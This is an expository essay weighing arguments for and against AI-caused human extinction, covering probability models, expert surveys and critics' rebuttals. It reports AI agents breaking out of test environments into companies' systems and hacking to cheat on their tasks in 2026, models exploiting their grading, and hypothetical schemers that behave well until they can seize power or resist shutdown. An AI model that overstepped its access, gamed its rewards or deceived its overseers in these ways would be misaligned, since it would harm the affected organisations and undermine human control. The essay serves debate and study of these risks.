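4. **Oversight.** Some systems have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

Each story has its own weakness. The money and talent going into AI make a plateau doubtful, and millions of systems with roughly human ability might be dangerous even if nobody built a superintelligence. A ban would have to cover the whole world, but every country would gain by breaking it. Alignment has to work even though AI systems and people may compete for the same resources and people plan to control the systems. Oversight relies on human supervisors and shutdown switches, which sometimes fail.

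Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead, so even small failure rates matter a great deal. A 0.1% annual risk of destruction becomes a 63% risk over a thousand years. If the annual risk fell quickly as people learned from experience, the total could stay small forever. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the decline would last, because developers would respond to any improvement in safety by building something more powerful.

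Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the calculation again multiplies conditional probabilities. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, gets a 6.25% risk of destruction. Giving each story a 10% chance results in a 66% risk, and giving each a 90% chance results in a 0.01% risk. The 66% risk is 6,561 times the 0.01% risk before rounding, although the chances given to each story differ only by a factor of nine.

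These figures also show how Yudkowsky's first error could arise. Suppose you think the pessimist and the optimist are equally likely to be right. Your estimate of the risk should then be the average of 66% and 0.01%, which is about 33%. If you instead gave every story a 50% chance and multiplied, you would get only 6.25%. That calculation ignores the fact that if the first story failed, it would be evidence that the pessimist was right, so you should lower your hopes for the other three.

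Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They argue that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% needs at least 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to put the risk below 5%. They consider this a strong commitment, though a reader impressed by how well current models behave may find 75% easy to accept. Their estimate also covers outcomes short of extinction, because they define humanity as failing to survive if its numbers fall drastically for thousands of years or if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives.

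The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list might be missing some survival stories, in which case the method would give only an upper bound on the risk. For example, well-behaved AI systems might restrain the dangerous ones without people having to do it. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are happy to add Dung's story as a fifth. They doubt that they have missed much, and compare the problem to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. But people know those reasons from going to many parties, and nobody has watched a civilization live alongside superintelligence, so a list of the ways it could go well is more likely to be incomplete.

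If a ban on further AI research is the most likely way for humanity to survive, preventing accidents could make survival less likely. This consequence of Cappelen and colleagues' approach is uncomfortable for safety researchers. Suppose a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because no disaster has happened, nobody bans further research, and by 2040 there is a system that the device can't stop. Cappelen and colleagues want people to be ready to use an accident or near miss to secure a ban, but they don't recommend causing accidents or standing by while they happen.

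### What researchers and forecasters have said

A 2023 survey covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Scher and colleagues report that 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 5%. Respondents who got differently worded questions were more worried, and on one version about half gave at least 10%.

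The result showed that a substantial minority of researchers took the danger seriously, but it is now out of date. According to Rendall and colleagues, the respondents thought there was an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many experts now expect this within a decade. The question's "e.g." also meant that someone worried about a permanent world dictatorship could give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

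In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament to see whether discussion would bring people's views closer together. The participants included 80 experts on AI or other global dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two away. They spent months exchanging arguments and earned rewards for persuading each other. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

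The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their low figure seriously, but it comes from questions about elections, wars and prices, and they did badly on AI. They expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2035, and the experts expected it in about 2030, but it happened in 2025. Anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress should have raised it, though someone who thought people would keep control of even very capable systems has less reason to do so.

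*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find the causes of their disagreement. One camp saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read them, and the survey can't show which explains the result. Either way, an expert's low estimate may not be a considered rejection of the extinction argument.

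### The warnings of 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the subject back into the news in September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources.

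*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researcher complained that his colleagues' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to move fast, though he did not accuse them of faking it. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

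The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

Hubinger's second statement is better evidence than his first. He is in charge of alignment research at Anthropic, so he is in an excellent position to know whether the company has a plan. Nobody is in a good position to know the probability of extinction, and he offered no calculation. The lack of a plan makes it hard to argue that the companies have the danger under control, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would be lethal, because a plan might still turn up or the problem might prove easier than it looks.

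Coxon told *Wired* that recent incidents, including July's breach of the AI company Hugging Face, had helped persuade him to speak out. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, describes how OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into some of Hugging Face's systems. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests mistakenly left connected to the internet. It first described these mainly as operational failures, but in September, after finding a fourth case, it said the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had also contributed.

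Some security specialists see these incidents as a new form of an old problem. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, says that they have generally been security incidents and that better security practices may be the more attainable place to start. But people developed those practices against human attackers, who, as Hall points out, eventually have to sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne worries about 10,000 agents working together, because she expects a smart and motivated collective to eventually succeed.

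Both interpretations can be right. A badly isolated test is a security failure, and a model that exploits it has still done something its developers didn't want. In Carlsmith's scheme such incidents are warning shots, and one of his reasons for giving premise 4 only 65% was that people might respond to them. More than 100 organizations did sign an open letter calling for joint action on cyberdefense. Stronger defenses would make break-ins harder, but they wouldn't change whatever led the models to attempt them.

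Two months later, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia's report of the talk, his reason was that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading.

Christiano didn't say how high the risk was. In 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI arriving at 20%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that period at 46%. The last two figures included causes other than takeover. A headline could have called any of the three his "probability of doom".

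Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke at the same event, said that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. His own judgment of the risk is more than 50%, but he usually gives a figure of about 10–20% because he knows many well-informed people who are less worried. The lower figure already takes their opinions into account, so counting it alongside theirs as an independent judgment would count those opinions twice.

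### What the estimates can show

These estimates look closer to each other than they are, because people are answering different questions.

| Person | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Above 10% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given | 20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | None given | 22% |
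| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization | None given | 10–25% |
| MacAskill | AI takeover | None given | About 1–40% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |

Carlsmith and Hubinger both say "above 10%", but Hubinger is far more pessimistic because he is predicting a worse event and expects it more than 30 years sooner. Amodei's wording, which Scher and colleagues quote, could cover a terrible war that most people survived.

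Nobody can test these numbers the way we test weather forecasts, by checking whether it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would survive it to check the forecasts. We would also learn little from surviving. Suppose you are evenly split today between thinking that Hubinger is right, at exactly 10%, and thinking that there is no risk at all. If everyone is still alive in ten years, you would still give his view a 47% chance of having been right. We can at least learn whose picture of AI is more accurate by checking predictions about smaller things, such as whether agents will resist shutdown in tests.

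The opinions we hear are not a random sample either. Only about 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Carlsmith warns that his friends and colleagues are mostly people who already worry about AI, and that this probably affects his judgment in ways he can't fully correct. People who think the danger is imaginary rarely take jobs in alignment research. But people who find the danger intolerable may quit AI companies, as Coxon did, and leave less worried colleagues behind.

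Money and reputation can push estimates in either direction. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful, and a safety charity may raise more if donors are frightened. But warnings can also bring regulation, which could cost an employee with shares in an AI company a lot of money. Researchers may also keep their estimates low to avoid sounding like cranks. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger publicly said something awkward for his employer, which suggests that both were sincere, though they could still be wrong.

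The estimates show that some people who know a lot about AI fear it could cause extinction, and that well-informed people disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred or more. That disagreement hardly matters for some decisions. A regulator who would refuse to license any product with a 1% chance of killing everyone would refuse at both Hubinger's 10% and MIRI's 90%.

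## The view that the extinction argument fails

People who reject the extinction argument disagree about where it goes wrong. Yann LeCun doubts that machines will want power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that people will let machines have it. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will improve itself fast enough to become far more capable than people. These objections can't all be combined into one case against the argument, because some of the critics contradict each other. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, while the computer scientist Cal Newport says nobody knows whether superintelligence is even possible.

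### LeCun: intelligence without a survival instinct

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution favored ancestors who did. They wrote that AI systems have no such history, so in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled" and a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals we give it. LeCun often gives the example of orangutans, which are very clever but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating anyone.

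LeCun denies the argument's third step, that the systems' goals will not be ours. His point works well against films in which machines crave power, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such a craving. In Stuart Russell's version of the argument, a robot told to fetch coffee resists shutdown because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. In an online exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun replied that only incompetent designers would leave themselves no way to add to the robot's objective when it misbehaved. But adding to the objective works only if the robot already accepts correction, and MIRI found no way to guarantee that.

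In 2025 LeCun wrote more specifically that engineers should hardwire guardrails into AI systems, including submission to humans and empathy, which he compared to animal instincts. His reassurance therefore depends on engineers getting the guardrails right, which pessimists doubt they can do. He then left Meta to found a company that works on alternatives to language models, so his reassurance also applies to a kind of AI that few people use yet. LeCun has long called language models a dead end on the way to human-level AI, but systems built on them have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and agents of this kind broke into other companies' computers in 2026.

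LeCun also expects defenses to keep up. In an interview that Koçak and colleagues analyzed, he predicted that people would have AI assistants at least as smart as the systems trying to manipulate them, and that these assistants would work like spam filters. He thinks breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy answers that permanent safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. That standard is too high if people can recover from most failures, as they do when some spam gets through, but a defense that sometimes fails isn't enough if a single failure could kill everyone.

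### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came only after factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

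Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help detect cases that doctors haven't noticed yet.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters, rather than hospitals, will set the pace. It expects the important ones to be AI companies, governments and armies. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay, which is a large gap given the wartime pressures Hendrycks describes.

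The two sides also disagree about how widely AI is used now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) cites a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys used different questions, so both figures could be right.

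Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly put most people out of work, but a weaker reason to doubt extinction, because a hostile system doesn't have to wait for customers to adopt it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that human attackers can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. The same is true of an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers.

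### Ability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor's more important argument separates what AI can do from what people let it do. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they argue that people would lose control only if the AI also gained power and used it against them. Pessimists doubt that people can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they want to make sure it has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power, using methods from engineering and computer security. Operators could give each system access only to what it needs, cut it off automatically when it crosses a limit, and make its actions reversible. Their argument denies the fourth step, that people will be unable to correct the systems or stop them.

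They also dispute the first step, that AI will far surpass people. They compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Most tests of persuasion don't settle this, because people lose little or nothing by giving in. In one test, the worst outcome for participants was giving a £20 bonus to charity.

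*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, expects both predictions to fail, though it grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035. Even if the predictions hold, a dangerous system might not need either skill, since it could accomplish a lot by hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in 2026 that automated tools had been "superhuman" at finding security flaws for years, and that defenders had used them well. But unlike the agents that hacked Hugging Face, those tools didn't pick their own targets.

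Chess is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between AI and people who use AI. They concede that a person using a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice, but they think few important tasks are like this. If science and military strategy turn out to be like chess, people using AI will simply do what it recommends, and their safety will depend on whether its advice is honest. Avoiding catastrophe would then depend more on solving the alignment problem than Narayanan and Kapoor hoped.

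Critics also say that intelligence is too poorly defined for anyone to rank different species on a single scale. The AI Futures Project answers with an old joke that, by the same reasoning, nobody could build a machine larger than a person, because it's unclear whether a 40-foot snake six inches wide is larger than a person. A jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, and a sufficiently capable AI system could be just as clearly more intelligent than us.

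### Testing before trusting

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect organizations to give important jobs to systems that haven't proved reliable in smaller ones. If someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory.

Pessimists reply that a system that understands what its testers want could behave well until it has enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect this deception. But their argument also depends on people deciding what a system can access, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face took access that nobody had granted them.

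Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. This is a good argument for more research, but not always for waiting until the research is done. Suppose astronomers had needed four years to get an answer and engineers had needed five years to prepare a mission to deflect the asteroid. If the engineers had waited for the answer, they would have started two years too late.

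Narayanan and Kapoor qualified the view in their original essay in a 2025 guide, where they said the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI became able to improve itself. At the time they thought researchers were nowhere close to that. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so "nowhere close" is out of date, even if people still direct much of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a better design can't remove limits outside the AI system, such as the time it takes to run experiments on people or change an institution.

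Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject of safety in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They offered the essay, more than 13,000 words on that summer's incidents, as a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers. They have never claimed that AI will stop advancing. Their original essay describes a world with much more advanced AI than today's, and they say they don't know what comes after that. A pessimist could accept much of their picture of the next decade or two and still expect extinction later.

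### Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion

Thorstad thinks the prediction of an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, first released as a working paper in 2022, he argues that the evidence is against it, partly because good ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades, but economists found that each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks to slow progress, and he notes that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains, for instance in how well programs play chess.

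Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends partly on how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose, for example, that the first improved AI takes 12 months to build, and each new AI does research twice as fast as the last. If each improvement is also 1.5 times as hard as the one before, the improvements take 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, and so on. Any number of improvements would then fit within four years, so this is an explosion. If each improvement is instead three times as hard as the one before, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down.

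Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, and 3 of those go to making chips and running experiments, which the AI can't speed up. However clever the AI becomes, each improvement will still take at least 3 months, so progress can never be more than four times as fast as at the start.

These doubts affect the first step, because an explosion is the usual explanation of how AI would get far ahead of us. Pessimists can reply that the chip industry kept up its pace by hiring more researchers, and that an AI company can add AI researchers as fast as it can find computers to run them on. Their argument also doesn't require an explosion. Even if bottlenecks held progress to four times its present speed, ten years of advances would arrive in two and a half. The AI Futures Project adds that its forecast doesn't involve a sudden jump, and that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast.

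Thorstad's argument is strongest against people who expect one system to leap ahead of everyone else within days. His demand for evidence was easier to press in 2022, when AI did very little AI research, than it is now.

### The 2026 incidents as a security problem

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport also denies the first step. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic have no idea how to build a superintelligence and would need many key innovations to do it. Claims like this have held up poorly. In August 2025, Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI might not get much better, but it improved greatly over the next year.

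Newport's explanation of the incidents is more useful. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents without trouble. The ones that worry him have hacking tools, a model with its safeguards removed, few limits on what they may do, and days to work without supervision. He wants companies to stop building this kind of agent, which he thinks their customers hardly need, and he now wants Congress to consider stepping in.

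Newport mentions that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. That is reassuring about ordinary use today. But if the scan covered 20 million records and missed nothing, the usual statistical rule implies that the true rate could still be as high as about one in 7 million, or roughly 150 serious incidents in a billion runs. Future agents will also be more capable than the ones OpenAI checked.

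The security specialists in Hall's article treat the break-ins as a faster version of an old problem that calls for stricter security practices. They deny that the break-ins show people losing control of AI, but they don't claim to have refuted the fourth step. Artem Dinaburg declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looks much harder to work on than computer security.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a much darker conclusion. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) wrote that his worry about people losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot". He was most scared by how the agents had communicated with each other and acted selflessly. Human criminals quarrel over money and inform on each other, which helps the police a great deal. If hundreds of agents are willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared task, defenders lose that advantage.

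### Is the claim too vague to assess?

Newport complains that people say "AI" when they mean one unusual kind of agent. The blogger Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *The potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, wants even more precision. He uses a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

For a flood, the hazard is the chance that the river overflows, the exposure is the value of the houses nearby, and the vulnerability is the share of that value the water would destroy. For extinction, the exposure is every human life from then on, but Benthall thinks the hazard and the vulnerability are unclear. If AI helps somebody design a deadly virus, the virus is the direct hazard, and how many people it could kill is a question for epidemiologists. He finds it odd that these warnings make people worry about AI rather than about weak public health systems.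 Somebody might also design the same virus later without AI.

When a threat arrives could matter a lot. If the world needs ten years to prepare for engineered viruses, and AI shortens the time until the first one from 15 years to five, people will die who would otherwise have lived. Pessimists also worry about an AI system that chooses its own methods. If people blocked its access to viruses, it could try something else, so assessing each weapon separately would understate the danger.

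Benthall does consider this version. Geoffrey Hinton had said on the BBC that a chicken could tell us what it's like not to be the most intelligent species. Benthall asks what makes people, who are numerous, varied and resilient, so vulnerable to domination. He wants researchers to study whether people could sabotage the AI's supplies of energy and parts, and who would pay its running costs. These are fair questions about the fourth and fifth steps, and pessimists too often answer them with analogies. The phrase in Benthall's title, which comes from Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee, is vague because it doesn't say which outcomes are as bad as extinction. But not every version of the argument is vague. Carlsmith named a series of events, a deadline and a probability for each.

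### Do the warnings serve the companies?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticizes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect us from it. Benthall notes that the warnings of September 2026 came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public.

Newport is as hostile to the companies as anyone, but he puts less weight on money as a motive. The more he talks to people connected with them, the more he thinks that they believe what they say about superintelligence, and that this belief explains their recklessness.

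Neither motive shows whether the danger is real. A man who sells fire extinguishers has a reason to exaggerate when he says your wiring is unsafe, but it is still worth asking an electrician. Self-interest also better explains the claim that one company can build superintelligence safely than the claim that nobody can. MIRI makes the second claim and wants to ban what the companies are trying to build. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that the AI executives who now support a slowdown may be serving themselves, but still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

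### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often complain that worrying about extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that AI could pose extreme risks, but says that more urgent harms should come first, especially because researchers have limited resources. It also mentions evidence that progress had slowed, but it was published in July 2025, days before the Mathematical Olympiad result that forecasters had expected to come years later.

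*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Torben Swoboda and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this complaint as a formal argument so that readers can judge its premises. The complaint succeeds only if talk of extinction draws attention or money away from present harms and those harms deserve it more. Even if both are true, that would not make any of the extinction argument's five steps false.

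Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from its immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in all, and showed some of them headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Those people became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments didn't measure what governments fund or what researchers choose to study. The two causes are more likely to compete there, because grant money spent on one can't be spent on the other.

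Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some remedies for one danger of AI make another worse. If governments let only a few companies have powerful AI, a superintelligence might be easier to contain than if everyone had access, but those companies would gain a great deal of power, and hospitals and schools might lose tools they need to defend themselves. Acting on a false alarm about extinction could therefore do damage. Pessimists answer that people could later repeal a mistaken law but could not reverse extinction. Both sides can support better security for hospitals and power grids, which would help against attacks by either people or machines.

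## Would advanced AI systems end up with goals that conflict with ours?

The extinction argument's third step is that superintelligent systems will not have our goals. Different goals don't have to conflict with ours, since an AI system could value prime numbers and also care about people. Pessimists therefore need to show that training is unlikely to produce a system that cares about people or reliably obeys them. They argue this mainly by comparing training with evolution and by counting the goals a system could have.

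### The comparison with evolution

Natural selection favors genes that get copied, yet it produced people who like sugar, fat, sex and company rather than people whose overriding goal is to leave as many descendants as possible. These tastes used to help people pass on their genes, because sweet food was usually nourishing and sex often led to children. Then people invented soft drinks and contraception, and could satisfy the tastes without making their genes any more likely to be passed on.

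MIRI concludes that even a process with one exact, simple target can produce minds that want something else. Suppose developers reward an AI system for answers that users rate highly. The system might come to pursue high ratings rather than the users' welfare. As long as helping people is the only way to get high ratings, nobody can tell which goal it has. A more capable system might find other ways to get them, much as humans, who evolved a taste for sugar, eventually invented soft drinks.

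The alignment researcher Quintin Pope thinks the comparison is bad. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he points out that evolution changes genes, not the contents of anyone's mind. The genes build a brain that does its own learning, guided by crude rewards such as the pleasure of eating sugar. At two updates a second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates before evolution makes one small adjustment. AI developers use *gradient descent*, an automatic procedure that directly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that produce its behavior.

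Pope also denies that people who drink soda resemble a trained AI system in unfamiliar surroundings. People today who love ice cream learned to love it by eating and enjoying it, not from life on the ancient savanna. In Pope's terms, ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs of the same kind of brain on different data. So the example doesn't show a mind that learned one thing in training and then did another after release.

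Pope would ignore evolution altogether as evidence about AI. He compares it to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers, he argues, have nothing to learn from that company because they can simply not use landmines. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap", since the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope was mainly writing about sudden jumps in ability, but he says much the same about goals. Evolution shows that a selection process can produce a mind with goals of its own. But it is a single case, and it worked differently from training, so we can't infer from it how often training will do the same.

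Pope is right about ice cream, but the lesson he draws from it is less reassuring than it sounds. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he says that developers can avoid the problem by not rewarding AI systems for bad actions. A commenter asked whether he was proposing to "use the true reward function", meaning a scoring rule that is already perfect. Pope concedes that avoiding rewards for bad actions isn't easy, because developers often don't know exactly what their scoring systems reward. For example, human raters who prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know" reward a bad action without realizing it.

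Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs from evolution, but think the differences make things worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their online supplement, they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to when lying is useful. Evolution had to use simpler solutions, such as making some people really care about honesty and friendship. A model trained by gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could talk like a friend without being one. *Human Values Are Contingent*, also in the supplement, compares such a system to a robot arm, which does the work of a human arm without containing any blood.

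The point about storage also counts against the argument that AI systems would end up with goals that conflict with ours. If training can store so much detail, it can also store a lot about what people want in particular situations, which evolution never could. And a system built from many separate habits may not have a single overriding goal that it would kill people to achieve.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* suggests that training a model for a task is closer to breeding animals than to natural selection. Breeders choose the traits they want and check the results, and dog breeding has mostly gone well. But no dog has ever been smarter than its breeder, as an advanced AI might be. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that an analogy is no substitute for a theory that data could refute, and this objection applies equally to optimistic analogies such as dog breeding.

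### Counting the possible goals

*Counting arguments in AI safety* states the other argument. A superintelligence could have any of a vast range of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with our survival. Unless we have a good reason to think that training selects goals from that fraction, we should expect its goals to be among the rest. MIRI's comparison to lottery tickets relies on the same reasoning.

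*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes a version of the counting argument that Carlsmith had applied to *schemers*, models that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals would give it a reason to behave well until it was free to pursue them. A model that values good behavior for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, there are therefore more possible schemers than models of the second kind, so training should usually produce a schemer.

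Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning fails for arithmetic. Researchers trained a network on 992 examples to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such pairs. A rule that gets all 992 examples right could still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other pairs, so the number of such rules has about 430 million digits. If training picked one of these rules at random, the network would get nearly every new sum wrong, but such networks learn to add.

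Networks can learn rules that work on their training examples but fail on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this, and the resulting networks got nearly everything right in training but did no better than chance on new examples. Their weights were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training still avoided the bad networks, and in one case it reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

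This is a strong reply to anyone who argues from the count alone, but it doesn't show which goals training favors. The network that learned to add was tested on new sums of the same kind as those it was trained on, whereas pessimists worry about situations unlike anything in training.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues found a case where training favored the wrong rule. They trained an agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Going right had earned the same score as getting the coin during training, and the agent had learned to go right. Moving the coin around in just a few percent of the training levels largely fixed the problem.

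A small amount of well-chosen data can correct an AI system's goal once developers know what to vary in the training examples. But they have to work that out first, and they can't safely train a system on examples in which it really could take over the world.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he prefers a looser version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should give that possibility substantial weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. They answer that people once made the same argument about networks memorizing their training examples. Even if we accept Carlsmith's version, "substantial weight" is closer to his estimates than to MIRI's 90%.

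Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI system has a goal stored inside it that explains its behavior. They think "goal" is just our label for a pattern of behavior. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that another model rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick a silly one in which the staff keep cleaning the room and never operate. They don't expect it to pick one to blackmail the hospital's administrator, because blackmail isn't what separated safe plans from risky ones in its data.

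That seems right for a system that only ranks plans, but it is less convincing for agents that work for hours and learn from what succeeds. OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in 2026 to cheat on their tasks, although nobody had asked them to.

### Learning from human writing

The counting argument also doesn't account for what models learn from. Pope argues that it is much easier to train a model to pursue a goal when there are many examples of people pursuing it. Human writing contains many examples of people being kind, keeping promises and looking after strangers, and almost none of people devoting their lives to making paperclips. A model that learns from this writing starts with goals much closer to ours than those of a mind picked at random.

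In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training an AI on human writing helps to align its goals with ours, but not by much. They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, instead of the complete works of Shakespeare, and correcting their typos. The monkeys' chances improve astronomically, but they still have almost no hope of succeeding. But monkeys type at random, while a model trained on human writing is more like a student who has read *Hamlet* a thousand times. The comparison is convincing only if you already think that training is close to random.

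They also say that caring about people in exactly the right way is a narrow target. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a taste for novelty. It might make everyone live the same "best" day over and over. They use the example to show that an AI with almost the right values could still produce a bad future, though they don't expect this particular outcome. But everyone in the example survives, and an AI has to get much less right to let people survive than to give them a wonderful future.

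Yudkowsky and Soares's better answer is that knowing human values isn't the same as holding them. A person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and a con artist may understand trust better than the victims do. MIRI says an AI system could likewise pass an ethics test without having human values. It also compares training an AI to teaching a tiger not to eat its trainer. The tiger learns what happens when it bites, but it doesn't come to want the trainer to live, and it may forget its lessons if it isn't fed.

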